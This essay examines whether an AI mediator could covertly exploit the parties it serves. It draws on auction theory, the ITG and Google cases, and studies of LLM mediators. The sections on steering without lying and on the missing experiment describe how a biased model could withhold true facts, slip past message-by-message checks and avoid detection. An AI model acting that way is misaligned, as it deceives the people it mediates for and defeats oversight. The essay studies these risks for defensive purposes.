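*Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who breaks the rules only in ways that bidders cannot detect, and so gives them no reason to grow suspicious. The mediator that told each firm the other had stayed out is a similar case.

Suppose three collectors send sealed bids of $1,000, $700 and $400 for a painting. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, here $700. Auctioneers use this format because it rewards honesty: a collector can safely bid her true limit, since her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. But the auctioneer learns that limit when he opens the envelopes. He can then invent a fourth bid of $990, so that the winner pays $990 instead of $700. She can't distinguish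 the invented bid from a real one, and the other two are told truthfully that they lost. The $700 bid is evidence of the fraud, but the collector who made it doesn't know that he came second and would have to compare notes with the winner to find out.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to software agents that rely on a mediator. In one of their examples, a mediator takes bribes to misreport facts about one agent to another. They argue that the mediator can do this without risk because no single agent can provide evidence of the cheating.

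Changing the format helps, but it means giving up something else. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that an auction designed to earn the most revenue can have at most two of three properties: it uses sealed bids, it makes honest bidding the best policy, and it gives the auctioneer no profitable way to cheat unnoticed. If the winner pays her own sealed bid, the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a bid, but everyone bids below their limit, as the suspicious buyer did. If the auctioneer calls out rising prices in an open room, honest bidding is again the best policy. He could still plant an accomplice to push the price past $700, but he doesn't know that the last collector will stop at $1,000, and if he goes too far he loses the sale. His ignorance of her limit protects her, and she would lose that protection with a mediator who has asked both sides for their limits in private meetings.

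Mediation also makes it harder for the two sides to compare what they have been told. If the mediator tells the supplier that the manufacturer will never go above $1.2 million, the supplier could check this only by asking the manufacturer, and both have agreed to keep their private discussions confidential. Sun and colleagues suggest cryptography as a partial remedy for auctions. Each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of its bid that it cannot change later, so the auctioneer cannot add a bid after reading the others. This is harder to do with a mediator's proposals, because they depend on judgement and conversation, although statistical tests over many disputes might reveal a lasting bias.

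### When a biased intermediary is better than none

Estate agents usually earn a percentage of the sale price, so they favour a high price. People know this and use them anyway. Yamaguchi (2025) offers a reason in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*. He compares a seller who names a price with an agent who proposes one to both sides and earns a commission from each. The agent cannot force anyone to accept or commit to a price in advance. If the commission is small enough, the best outcome with the agent can produce a higher total gain than the best outcome without her.

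Suppose, for example, that the seller's limit is 1 with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise 4, the buyer's limit is 3 with a probability of 55 per cent and otherwise 6, and the commission is negligible. Left alone, a seller at 1 asks for 6, because a 45 per cent chance of gaining 5 is better than a certain gain of 2. Buyers at 3 then refuse, although a sale at a price between 1 and 3 would have benefited both sides. The average total gain is about 1.85, out of a possible 2.62.

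Now suppose the parties report their limits through a neutral channel that suggests a price to the agent without telling her what they reported. If the seller reports 1, the channel suggests 3. If the seller reports 4 and the buyer 6, it suggests 6 four times out of five and 3 otherwise. A seller whose limit really is 4 refuses 3, and the sale falls through. Because of this risk, a seller at 1 does better by telling the truth, which gains 2 for certain, than by claiming to be at 4, which gains 1.98 on average. The agent prefers high prices but still proposes 3 when the channel suggests it, because holding out for 6 would earn her slightly less on average. The average total gain is now about 2.56.

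The seller could not have run this scheme himself, since a seller who knows his limit is 4 will never propose a price of 3. Yamaguchi stresses that the agent will propose it because she does not know the seller's limit. If she knew both limits, she would propose 6 to every buyer whose limit is 6, and buyers would start to lie. His result therefore gives little reason to trust a mediator that has heard everything and whose bias nobody knows. The result also requires a small commission, and in his model an unbiased intermediary always does better than a biased one. He contrasts this with Kydd's 2003 model of international conflict, in which a mediator can lower the risk of war only if it is biased.

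### ITG's secret trading desk

A dark pool is a private share market whose operator knows customers' orders but hides them from other traders. Large investors use one because the price tends to rise when other traders learn that someone wants a million shares. ITG had run a dark pool called POSIT since 1987 and described itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning one that trades for its clients and never for itself.

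In April 2010 ITG secretly began trading for itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) described what happened in an order against the firm, and ITG admitted the facts. A small team inside the company, known as Project Omega, connected its trading software to a live feed that ITG's sales and support staff used. For each order that ITG's algorithms were handling for other brokerage firms, the feed showed the client's identity, the share, whether the client was buying or selling, the quantity and the target price. No other participant in POSIT had access to the feed.

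The SEC gives an example of how Omega used this information. Buyers on the public exchanges are offering $10.00 for a share and sellers are asking $10.02. Omega sees that a client is about to buy. It buys the share on a public exchange for $10.00, waits for ITG's software to send the client's order to POSIT, and sells the client the share there for $10.02. If they had traded at the midpoint, the client would have paid $10.01.

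For this to work, the client's order had to be set to accept the worst of the publicly displayed prices, a setting called "aggressive". One of Omega's programmers contacted the staff who ran POSIT and the algorithms to make sure that the chosen clients' orders had this setting. When some trades went through at the midpoint instead, the executive in charge had his team investigate why. Omega therefore had private information and could also influence the terms of the trades. The team also chose which clients to exploit, calculating its profit from each and ceasing to trade with a few of them.

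A second strategy used a feed of trades that ITG had carried out for clients in other firms' dark pools. If a client had just sold at $10.01 in one of those pools, Omega guessed that more buyers were waiting there, bought shares elsewhere at $10.00 and tried to sell them to those buyers for a gain of a cent a share.

Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, some 262 million of them with clients in POSIT, and brought in $2,081,304, or about a sixth of a cent per share. The clients on the other side of its POSIT trades were professional brokerage firms, and the SEC describes them as unsuspecting. Any one of them would have found it very hard to notice a loss of a cent or two on a share whose price changes every second.

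ITG's own safeguards failed as well. In April and June 2010 its compliance department issued written policies that barred Omega from seeing clients' orders. But the executive who ran Omega also managed POSIT and the trading algorithms, kept his access to both, and misled the compliance department about how Omega worked. That December the chief executive wanted material for a board presentation and sent two colleagues to question Omega's head, who admitted what the team had been doing. ITG suspended trading, reprimanded him and within two weeks let Omega start again without the live feeds. He was still in charge, and his team could still see who the clients were. ITG dismissed him and closed the project in July 2011, about fifteen months after it began, but did not tell its clients.

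In its August 2015 order, the SEC did not explain how it had learned of the project. ITG gave up the revenue and paid interest and an $18 million penalty, which the SEC (2015) called its largest so far against a trading venue of this kind.

A further order concerns leaks that lasted longer, and here ITG neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2018) found that from November 2010 to July 2015 ITG sent about ten high-speed trading firms two lists every morning, one of the shares most in demand in POSIT the day before and one of the shares traded most. A share that was high on one list but not the other probably still had buyers or sellers waiting, and an ITG salesperson wrote that he advised firms to look for such shares. The lists included trades by clients who had asked ITG to keep theirs confidential. Some clients had also asked in writing, as a careful party to a mediation would,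 whether ITG passed information about their orders to third parties, and ITG falsely replied that it did not. Other failures to protect clients' data lasted until 2017, two years after the first settlement. The SEC imposed another $12 million penalty.

### Google on both sides of the auction

When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software, called an ad server, offers the empty advertising space for sale. An exchange holds an auction among advertisers, and the winning advertisement appears as the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and the exchange AdX, which charges publishers a 20 per cent fee. It also owns a buying tool, part of what is now Google Ads, through which advertisers bid. Google could see the minimum prices publishers set and many of the bids advertisers were willing to make, and it wrote the rules for matching them.

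In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two products together for more than a decade. She did not accept the government's claim about a third market, for the networks that advertisers use to buy space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) summarises her findings that Google adopted dozens of policies that put competitors at a disadvantage and manipulated auctions in favour of its own business. Three of these policies show how the owner of an auction can influence its outcome.

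Under First Look, AdX could buy a publisher's space before other exchanges could bid. Last Look let AdX see the best rival bid before deciding what to offer. Suppose that bid is $2.00 per thousand views, and an advertiser using AdX would pay up to $3.00. If the advertiser had to guess what rivals would bid, it might offer $2.50. With Last Look it can win at $2.01, so the publisher gets 49 cents less. AdX used rivals' bids to keep the price down, unlike the dishonest auctioneer in the earlier example, who used a buyer's private bid to raise it.

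Publishers could protect themselves by setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others, as the suspicious seller in the model asks for more than its limit. Google's Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019, ended this by requiring the same minimum for everyone. Montoya writes that such policies led to publishers being overcharged and gave Google full control over how publishers priced their ad space.

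Publishers knew about these pricing rules, since they had to set their minimum prices under them, but they had no good alternative. Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded* describes the court's concern that neither publishers nor advertisers could avoid Google even if they wanted to. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, parties who understand what the broker is doing can protect themselves by misreporting their limits. These publishers lost part of that defence, and they stayed because leaving would have cost them more.

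Other parts of the business remained hidden. The Justice Department and 17 states sued Google in January 2023, and the trial made many of its internal documents and emails public. In a separate lawsuit, Texas and other states have alleged something much closer to the invented bid. They say Google claimed to run second-price auctions but in some of them charged the advertiser the second-highest bid, paid the publisher only the third-highest, and used the difference to help its own buying tool win other auctions. Google disputes this.

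In the Virginia case, the government wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish the code that DFP uses to make its final choice of advertisement. AdExchanger's *How Google Stands In The DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* reports that publishing the code would have been a way to confirm that Google wasn't manipulating the auctions. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) describes the two-page order of 2 September 2026 in which Brinkema rejected both proposals. The court unsealed her 106-page explanation two weeks later. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google keeps both products but has to change how it runs them, and that a monitor will check that it does. These requirements last six years, instead of the fifteen that the government wanted.

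Several of the new duties address undetectable deviations. According to Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google's vertically integrated ad stack?*, Google must give publishers data on winning and losing bids in AdX and explain how DFP chose each winner, including the prices of the other candidates. In the painting auction, such data would have let the winner see that nobody had bid $990. Google must also phase out the Unified Pricing Rules for most sales through exchanges, and it may not bring back First Look or Last Look, which it had already abandoned.

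Opinions differ on whether this will work. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had won "substantial relief", while Montoya thinks the ruling changes very little. Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, told Digiday that he expects Google to keep narrow promises about old tactics while inventing new tactics, and that he doubts publishers will be able to audit what happens to their data. His worry would apply equally to an AI mediator that had to disclose its methods, because a list of forbidden tricks covers only those that someone has already discovered.

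Google says it will appeal the finding on its publishing tool. In early October, the Justice Department and Google still disagreed about how long Google should have to make the changes and who should monitor them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). Publishers are also suing Google in New York, where a trial is due in April 2027. Google wants to pause that case during its appeal, and Gannett, the Daily Mail and others asked the judge in late October to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

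### Where the comparison with an AI fails

Both firms wanted money, which made them easier to catch and deter. Trading revenue appears in a company's accounts, and ITG's penalty in the first case was nearly nine times what Omega had brought in. Google's employees wrote emails that a court could order the company to hand over. ITG's executive had colleagues who could question him and an employer who could dismiss him.

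Courts can fine the company that operates an AI mediator and demand its documents, but the AI itself has no savings or career to lose. If its goal weren't money, there might be no suspicious revenue for an auditor to trace. It could also keep lying when questioned, as ITG's executive did until December 2010. In other ways an AI would be easier to investigate than he was. The operator can keep a complete record of every conversation, and can rerun the same dispute with the parties' names swapped to see whether the AI's proposal changes.

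The motives differ too. Google's conduct was company policy, so the nearest equivalent in mediation is a corrupt operator. ITG's executive comes closer to misalignment, because he broke written instructions and misled the people meant to supervise him. But he was trying to make his employer's project profitable, a goal the firm shared. When the firm learned what he had done, it kept him on for another seven months. An AI with a goal that its operator rejected could not expect such leniency, so it would have more reason to hide.

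The ITG and Google cases are therefore evidence that an intermediary can have the opportunity to exploit its clients, but they are little evidence about whether an AI would want to. ITG had private information and some control over the terms, and it exploited professional clients for more than a year with no sign that they noticed. We can't infer from these cases how often this happens, because we know about both firms through later investigations and don't know how many other intermediaries stayed honest or cheated without being caught.

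## Language models that draft agreements, from the Habermas Machine onward

At ITG and Google, people chose the goal and software carried it out. Researchers have since tested language models that do the mediator's work themselves, questioning each side in private, proposing terms and writing the text for everyone to approve. These experiments are good evidence of how readily people accept terms that a machine has drafted. But because the developers meant the models to help the parties, the experiments are only indirect evidence of what a model with other goals could do with that acceptance.

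### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. They call it a caucus mediator because it deals with each person privately.

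A group of about five people receives a question about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Then:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging from what that person wrote.
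4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, with equal weight for everyone, and outputs the winner.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the group's favourite goes back to everyone.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite. The system writes revised statements, the group ranks those too, and everyone finally chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

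Each round took about 15 minutes. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Tessler and colleagues built the first model by further training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

Step 3 would be most useful to a biased mediator. The mediator in the parts dispute had to ask both firms for their limits, whereas the Habermas Machine estimates from a single paragraph what each person will accept. Tessler and colleagues used these predictions to find the statement the group would like best. A system with another goal could use them to find the statement that best served that goal, among those the group would accept. The participants' vote in step 5 offers some protection, but they can choose only among statements the system has selected.

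### What people made of its statements

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. This lead was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and people tend to rate longer statements higher, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length.

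Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those written by people, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's views did not differ significantly. A machine's draft may therefore look more neutral than a person's without being a fairer summary.

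Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. After mediation, the average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But people also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the mediation procedure may be the cause, rather than anything specific to the AI.

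Minority opinions had at least proportional weight in the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the members of groups that disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

A further trial resembled a citizens' assembly. Two hundred people, chosen to represent the UK population, met online for three weekly sessions and discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. When many separate groups move in the same direction after using the same mediator, the reason could be good deliberation or a slant in the model. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards "yes" more often when the machine's statements leaned that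 way, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). That is reassuring about this system, which nobody had tried to tilt, but the estimated effect was positive and the test could have missed a small one.

### Approval is not the same as agreement

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Most of the later work consists of critiques, extensions and related experiments.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the approval ratings would look the same whether the participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that everyone could tolerate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler's group, partly answers this by defining common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. By that definition, finding tolerable wording counts as success.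 But a signed settlement binds the parties whether they were persuaded or merely didn't object, and high approval ratings show only that a mediator can find terms people will sign.

Other critics object to the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which treats consensus as a precondition of discussion, not its purpose. The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's point that the training data, the optimisation target and the method of combining votes all contain choices about what deliberation is for. Developers make these choices, and participants see only the resulting statements.

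Several studies have tested language models that guide a live discussion instead of drafting its conclusion. A common task is the hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) ran such a task with 1,475 people in 281 groups. GPT-4o got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave a hiring task to 138 groups of three, with the model writing to each member privately in some groups and to the whole group in others. Members revealed more about the best candidate when the model wrote to the whole group, and spent less time repeating what everyone already knew when it wrote to them privately. The choice of channel changed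 which facts reached the group even though the model did not know which candidate was best.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports more worrying results. Groups of three divided a donation budget among charities, with 204 people in a first study and 675 in a second. The models did not significantly improve consensus, yet people consistently preferred discussions with a model. Their main reason was that these discussions felt more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The paper also reports that the models measurably steered the groups while people felt the process had improved. People's sense that the process was fair was therefore a poor guide to what had happened.

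An AI can influence a group without being its mediator. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that agents with no special role can shift the conventions a group settles on just by taking part, and warns that the result may look from outside like any other consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate in people's place, since reading and replying take more time than most people have. This saves effort but removes the occasions on which a person might notice that a draft had drifted.

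### Mediating a quarrel over a basketball shirt

In a dispute, unlike a political discussion, each party wants something from the other and is often angry. In early tests of dispute mediation, models wrote messages that were not sent to real parties. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) had language models and people choose and write interventions for 50 invented disputes. In a blind evaluation, raters scored the models at least as highly as the people.

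*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, used a larger collection of role-played quarrels, in which a buyer has ordered a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4 read the recorded quarrels message by message and marked where it would step in. On average, it rated the need to intervene at 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that later collapsed and 3.2 in those that ended in a deal. Of 106 people who compared one of its interventions with one by an untrained person, 71 preferred the model's.

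In a second study, untrained people mediated 98 live disputes, and Hale and colleagues compared when the mediators intervened with when a model would have. In the half of the disputes where the mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11 per cent ended without a deal, compared with 29 per cent in the other half. The trend was not statistically significant, and easy disputes may leave a mediator less room to differ from the model. Hale and colleagues say that only a live test could show whether the model's timing helps parties reach a deal.

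*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between a buyer and a seller. The study recruited 164 people to play the seller and 50 to mediate, and assigned each seller a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. GPT-4o always played the buyer. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 monitored the conversation and decided when to intervene, and the full version wrote the messages. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did and proposed more trade-offs. There was also marginally significant evidence that it helped the parties more when their priorities differed enough to make trade-offs worthwhile. The human mediators were novices, and only one party to each dispute was a person, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a professional mediator.

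The design is unusually relevant here because the mediator could see both sides' private priorities. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. The buyer's points were fixed:

| Issue | Value to the buyer | Average value to a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 38.9 for giving none |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 if it comes down | 15.7 if it stays |
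| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 if it stays | 30.3 if it comes down |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

A good mediator would notice that the buyer's review matters twice as much to the seller as to the buyer, and would suggest that the buyer remove it in return for a refund. A biased mediator could do this too, and then always encourage the buyer to let the seller's review stay. The buyer would lose 16 points and the average seller would gain 15.7, so the parties' total, which Hale and Gratch use to measure joint gains, would fall by only 0.3. A researcher comparing the separate scores across many disputes would see the pattern. But the buyer, having just received a refund after an unpleasant argument, would probably think the mediator had done well.

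### Trust after ten minutes

Many mediators speak to each party before the parties meet. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. They used four copies of GPT-4o to build a system that holds these conversations. One copy estimates what the person wants, one talks with them, one checks each message before it is sent, and one writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint meeting.

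Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. Average trust on a five-point scale rose about as much with the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47) as with the human mediators (from 3.09 to 3.73). The system also estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators. The groups were small, and the students had nothing at stake. The system was instructed not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, but to answer honestly if asked.

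A flaw in the system shows how bias could get past a check that reviews messages one at a time. The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9 per cent. Students who talked to it came to see the issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to see them as less important, which makes compromise easier. The checking module rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages, because individually they were unobjectionable. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and gave the checker stricter rules. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8 per cent. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. People may trust a mediator partly because it agrees with them, although two small studies can't establish this.

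The system never received the flatmates' preferences and had no second party to favour. But Bergen and Kraus plan to run it for every party to a dispute at once and give the reports to a human mediator. They warn that these reports could misrepresent what a party wants. The mediator would still run the meeting, but would know the parties largely through what the AI included in its reports.

### Steering without lying

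Mediators have always decided what to pass on. Some of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed practise shuttle diplomacy, in which the parties sit in separate rooms and learn about each other only through the mediator. One of them would like an AI "tone-meter" that turns an insult about a missed school run into a calm remark about who was collecting the child. Few people would object to a mediator leaving out an insult, but a mediator with that discretion can also leave out a fact, and so change a party's decision without saying anything false.

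Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far this can go in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but it also applies to a settlement. Suppose the supplier in the parts dispute thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its legal case is weak, and will accept the current offer only if it comes to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The mediator has spoken to the manufacturer and knows whether the case is weak. The mediator's file always contains one true fact that looks bad for the supplier, such as an email admitting the delay. If the supplier's case is strong, the file also contains a second true fact that outweighs the first, such as a letter in which the manufacturer agreed to later delivery.

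If the mediator always passes on everything, the supplier settles in the 30 per cent of cases in which it has only the email to worry about. If the mediator says nothing, the supplier never settles. Now suppose the mediator wants a settlement and leaves out the letter in three sevenths of the strong cases. The supplier then hears only about the email with a probability of

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and, when it does, the chance that its case is weak is 0.3 / 0.6, or exactly 50 per cent. It settles. The mediator has doubled the rate of settlement to 60 per cent, and the supplier agrees each time even though it knows the policy. No policy can do better against a supplier that understands it, because the supplier's beliefs must average out at the original 30 per cent, and a belief of at least 50 per cent in more than 60 per cent of cases would push the average too high.

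A trusting supplier assumes that the mediator would have mentioned a letter if one existed, so the mediator can leave the letter out every time.

| When the case is strong, the mediator leaves out the letter | Settlements if the supplier knows the policy | Settlements if it assumes it hears everything |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 30% |
| Three times in seven | 60% | 60% |
| Always | 0% | 100% |

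The supplier decides correctly if it settles a weak case or fights a strong one. Without a mediator, it would always fight and be right 70 per cent of the time. Under the policy that produces 60 per cent settlements, it is right in all the weak cases and four sevenths of the strong ones, which is also 70 per cent of the total. A supplier that knows the policy is therefore no worse off than it would be alone, but the mediator keeps the whole benefit of its information, as it kept the gains from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trusting supplier is right only 30 per cent of the time, so it would have done better without a mediator.

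The middle policy works only if the mediator is bound to it, as with the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Otherwise the mediator would be tempted to leave out the letter every time. Human mediators can rarely commit themselves this way. An AI system could come closer if its operator published its instructions and let outsiders test it, but a misaligned model might not follow those instructions.

An ordinary goal, such as getting the parties to settle, could be enough to motivate the mediator. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties reached an agreement, and many real mediators take pride in their settlement rate. A mediator that wanted a dispute to continue could use the same method in reverse, by mentioning the letter and leaving out the email. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a "prioritization challenge" that makes such filtering harder to judge. An AI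 agent has to decide whose values come first among the parties, the lead mediator, the institution and the paying client, and any answer will disappoint someone. The system's developers may therefore see favouring the client as a reasonable design choice.

### How persuasive current models are

In the supplier's case, each message can only change what the supplier believes about the facts. A conversation can persuade in more ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models persuade people in conversation. In its four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders.

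The most skilled humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A conversation with one of them moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about a non-political subject. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved agreement by 4.1 points more than they did. In the final experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by about 21 pence.

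The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner told them was false. A dishonest mediator could therefore probably persuade people with lies, but it may not need to, because a long series of true claims that all supported the same conclusion could work about as well.

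When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. That decay would matter a good deal in an election campaign but less in a mediation, where the effect has to last only until both sides sign.

The effect may be weaker in a real dispute. The participants had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a firm with $300,000 at stake has lawyers and a motive to resist. The AI also had instructions to persuade, not to mediate, and argued for one position with one person. But the effect could also be stronger, because everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, and a mediator would already have the parties' trust and know what worries them. Limiting the length and speed of an AI mediator's messages looks like an easy safeguard, though the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

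### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the parties notice when an AI mediator has been given a hidden goal. Three searches of the preprint site arXiv found no clear case, though they could have missed a study published elsewhere. The charity experiment comes closest because it measured both steering and satisfaction, but it compared different models and styles of facilitation.

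*Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) compares a model given a dangerous objective directly with a chain of models in which a message, rewritten to obey certain constraints, comes between the objective and the advice. Over 25 trade-off questions, the chain's advice was more in line with the target, mainly because fewer answers went the opposite way. The paper concludes that rewriting a message under constraints does not by itself make it neutral, and that auditors need to test the whole chain from the objective to the advice. A mediator that rewords one party's messages for the other raises the same difficulty, although the paper studies messages between parts of an AI system rather than between people in a dispute.

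The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could take the dispute over the shirt, secretly instruct the AI mediator to get the seller's review left up, and ask the parties afterwards whether the mediator had been fair. If the review came down in half of all disputes with an honest mediator and in 30 per cent with the biased one, then by a standard calculation an investigator would need about 93 disputes from each mediator for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A buyer sees only one dispute, and because the review would stay up half the time even with an honest mediator, the buyer could not tell from that outcome alone whether the mediator was biased.

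## A model sealed inside secure hardware

The parties could try to remove a mediator's opportunities for abuse instead of watching for signs of it. They could do without a mediator by computing the answer jointly, which works well for simple questions. Or they could run a language model inside hardware that stops it from keeping or passing on what they tell it. A sealed model can handle the open-ended questions that mediators deal with, but it can still choose among the answers it is allowed to give.

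### Computing the answer without a mediator

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing their wealth. His problem began the study of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private information and learn nothing beyond that result. The two firms in the parts dispute could use it to find out whether an agreement is possible. They would compare the supplier's limit of $1.1 million with the manufacturer's limit of $1.6 million and learn only that the manufacturer's is higher.

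Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, outline the usual method for two parties, known as garbled circuits. For the two firms it would work like this:

1. The firms write the comparison as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps that each turn two bits into one.
2. The supplier's computer replaces every possible 0 and 1 in the circuit with a secret key. It encrypts the table for each step so that the keys for the two inputs unlock only the key for the correct output. Then it sends the manufacturer this scrambled circuit, with the keys that stand for the supplier's own limit.
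3. The manufacturer needs the keys for its limit but doesn't want to reveal the limit. It gets them by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the sender offers two keys and the receiver obtains one without the sender learning which.
4. The manufacturer's computer works through the circuit and arrives at an encrypted answer, which the supplier helps it decrypt.

The method does not hide information that a firm can work out from the answer. If the firms also computed the midpoint of $1.35 million, the supplier could use its own limit of $1.1 million to work out that the manufacturer's was $1.6 million. Each firm would also still have a reason to enter a false limit, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to every bargaining procedure, including encrypted ones.

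Danish farmers used multi-party computation in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe this auction in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* as the first large-scale practical use of the technology. Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor, could have run the auction itself, but the bids would have revealed farmers' productivity and finances, which it could have used in later price negotiations. In a survey, 78 per cent of farmers agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. Hiring a consultancy as auctioneer would have been very expensive, and Danisco and the farmers would still have had to agree on its security policy.

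Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran a server, and the three servers jointly acted as the auctioneer. The system split every quantity in a bid into three shares. To share a bid for 40 tonnes, for example, it could pick a random slope of 7 and give the servers the values of 40 + 7x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 54 and 61. Any two servers could work out the bid from their shares, but one server alone could not, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. (The real system used arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes a single share completely uninformative.) If the shares of another farmer's bid for 25 tonnes are 37, 49 and 61, each server can add its own two shares, giving 84, 103 and 122, which lie on a line that starts at 65, the total of the two bids.

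The servers could therefore add up supply and demand at each price without seeing anyone's bid. To find the price at which supply came closest to demand, they compared the totals at the middle price, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports that three PCs set the price from about 2,400 bids without decrypting them.

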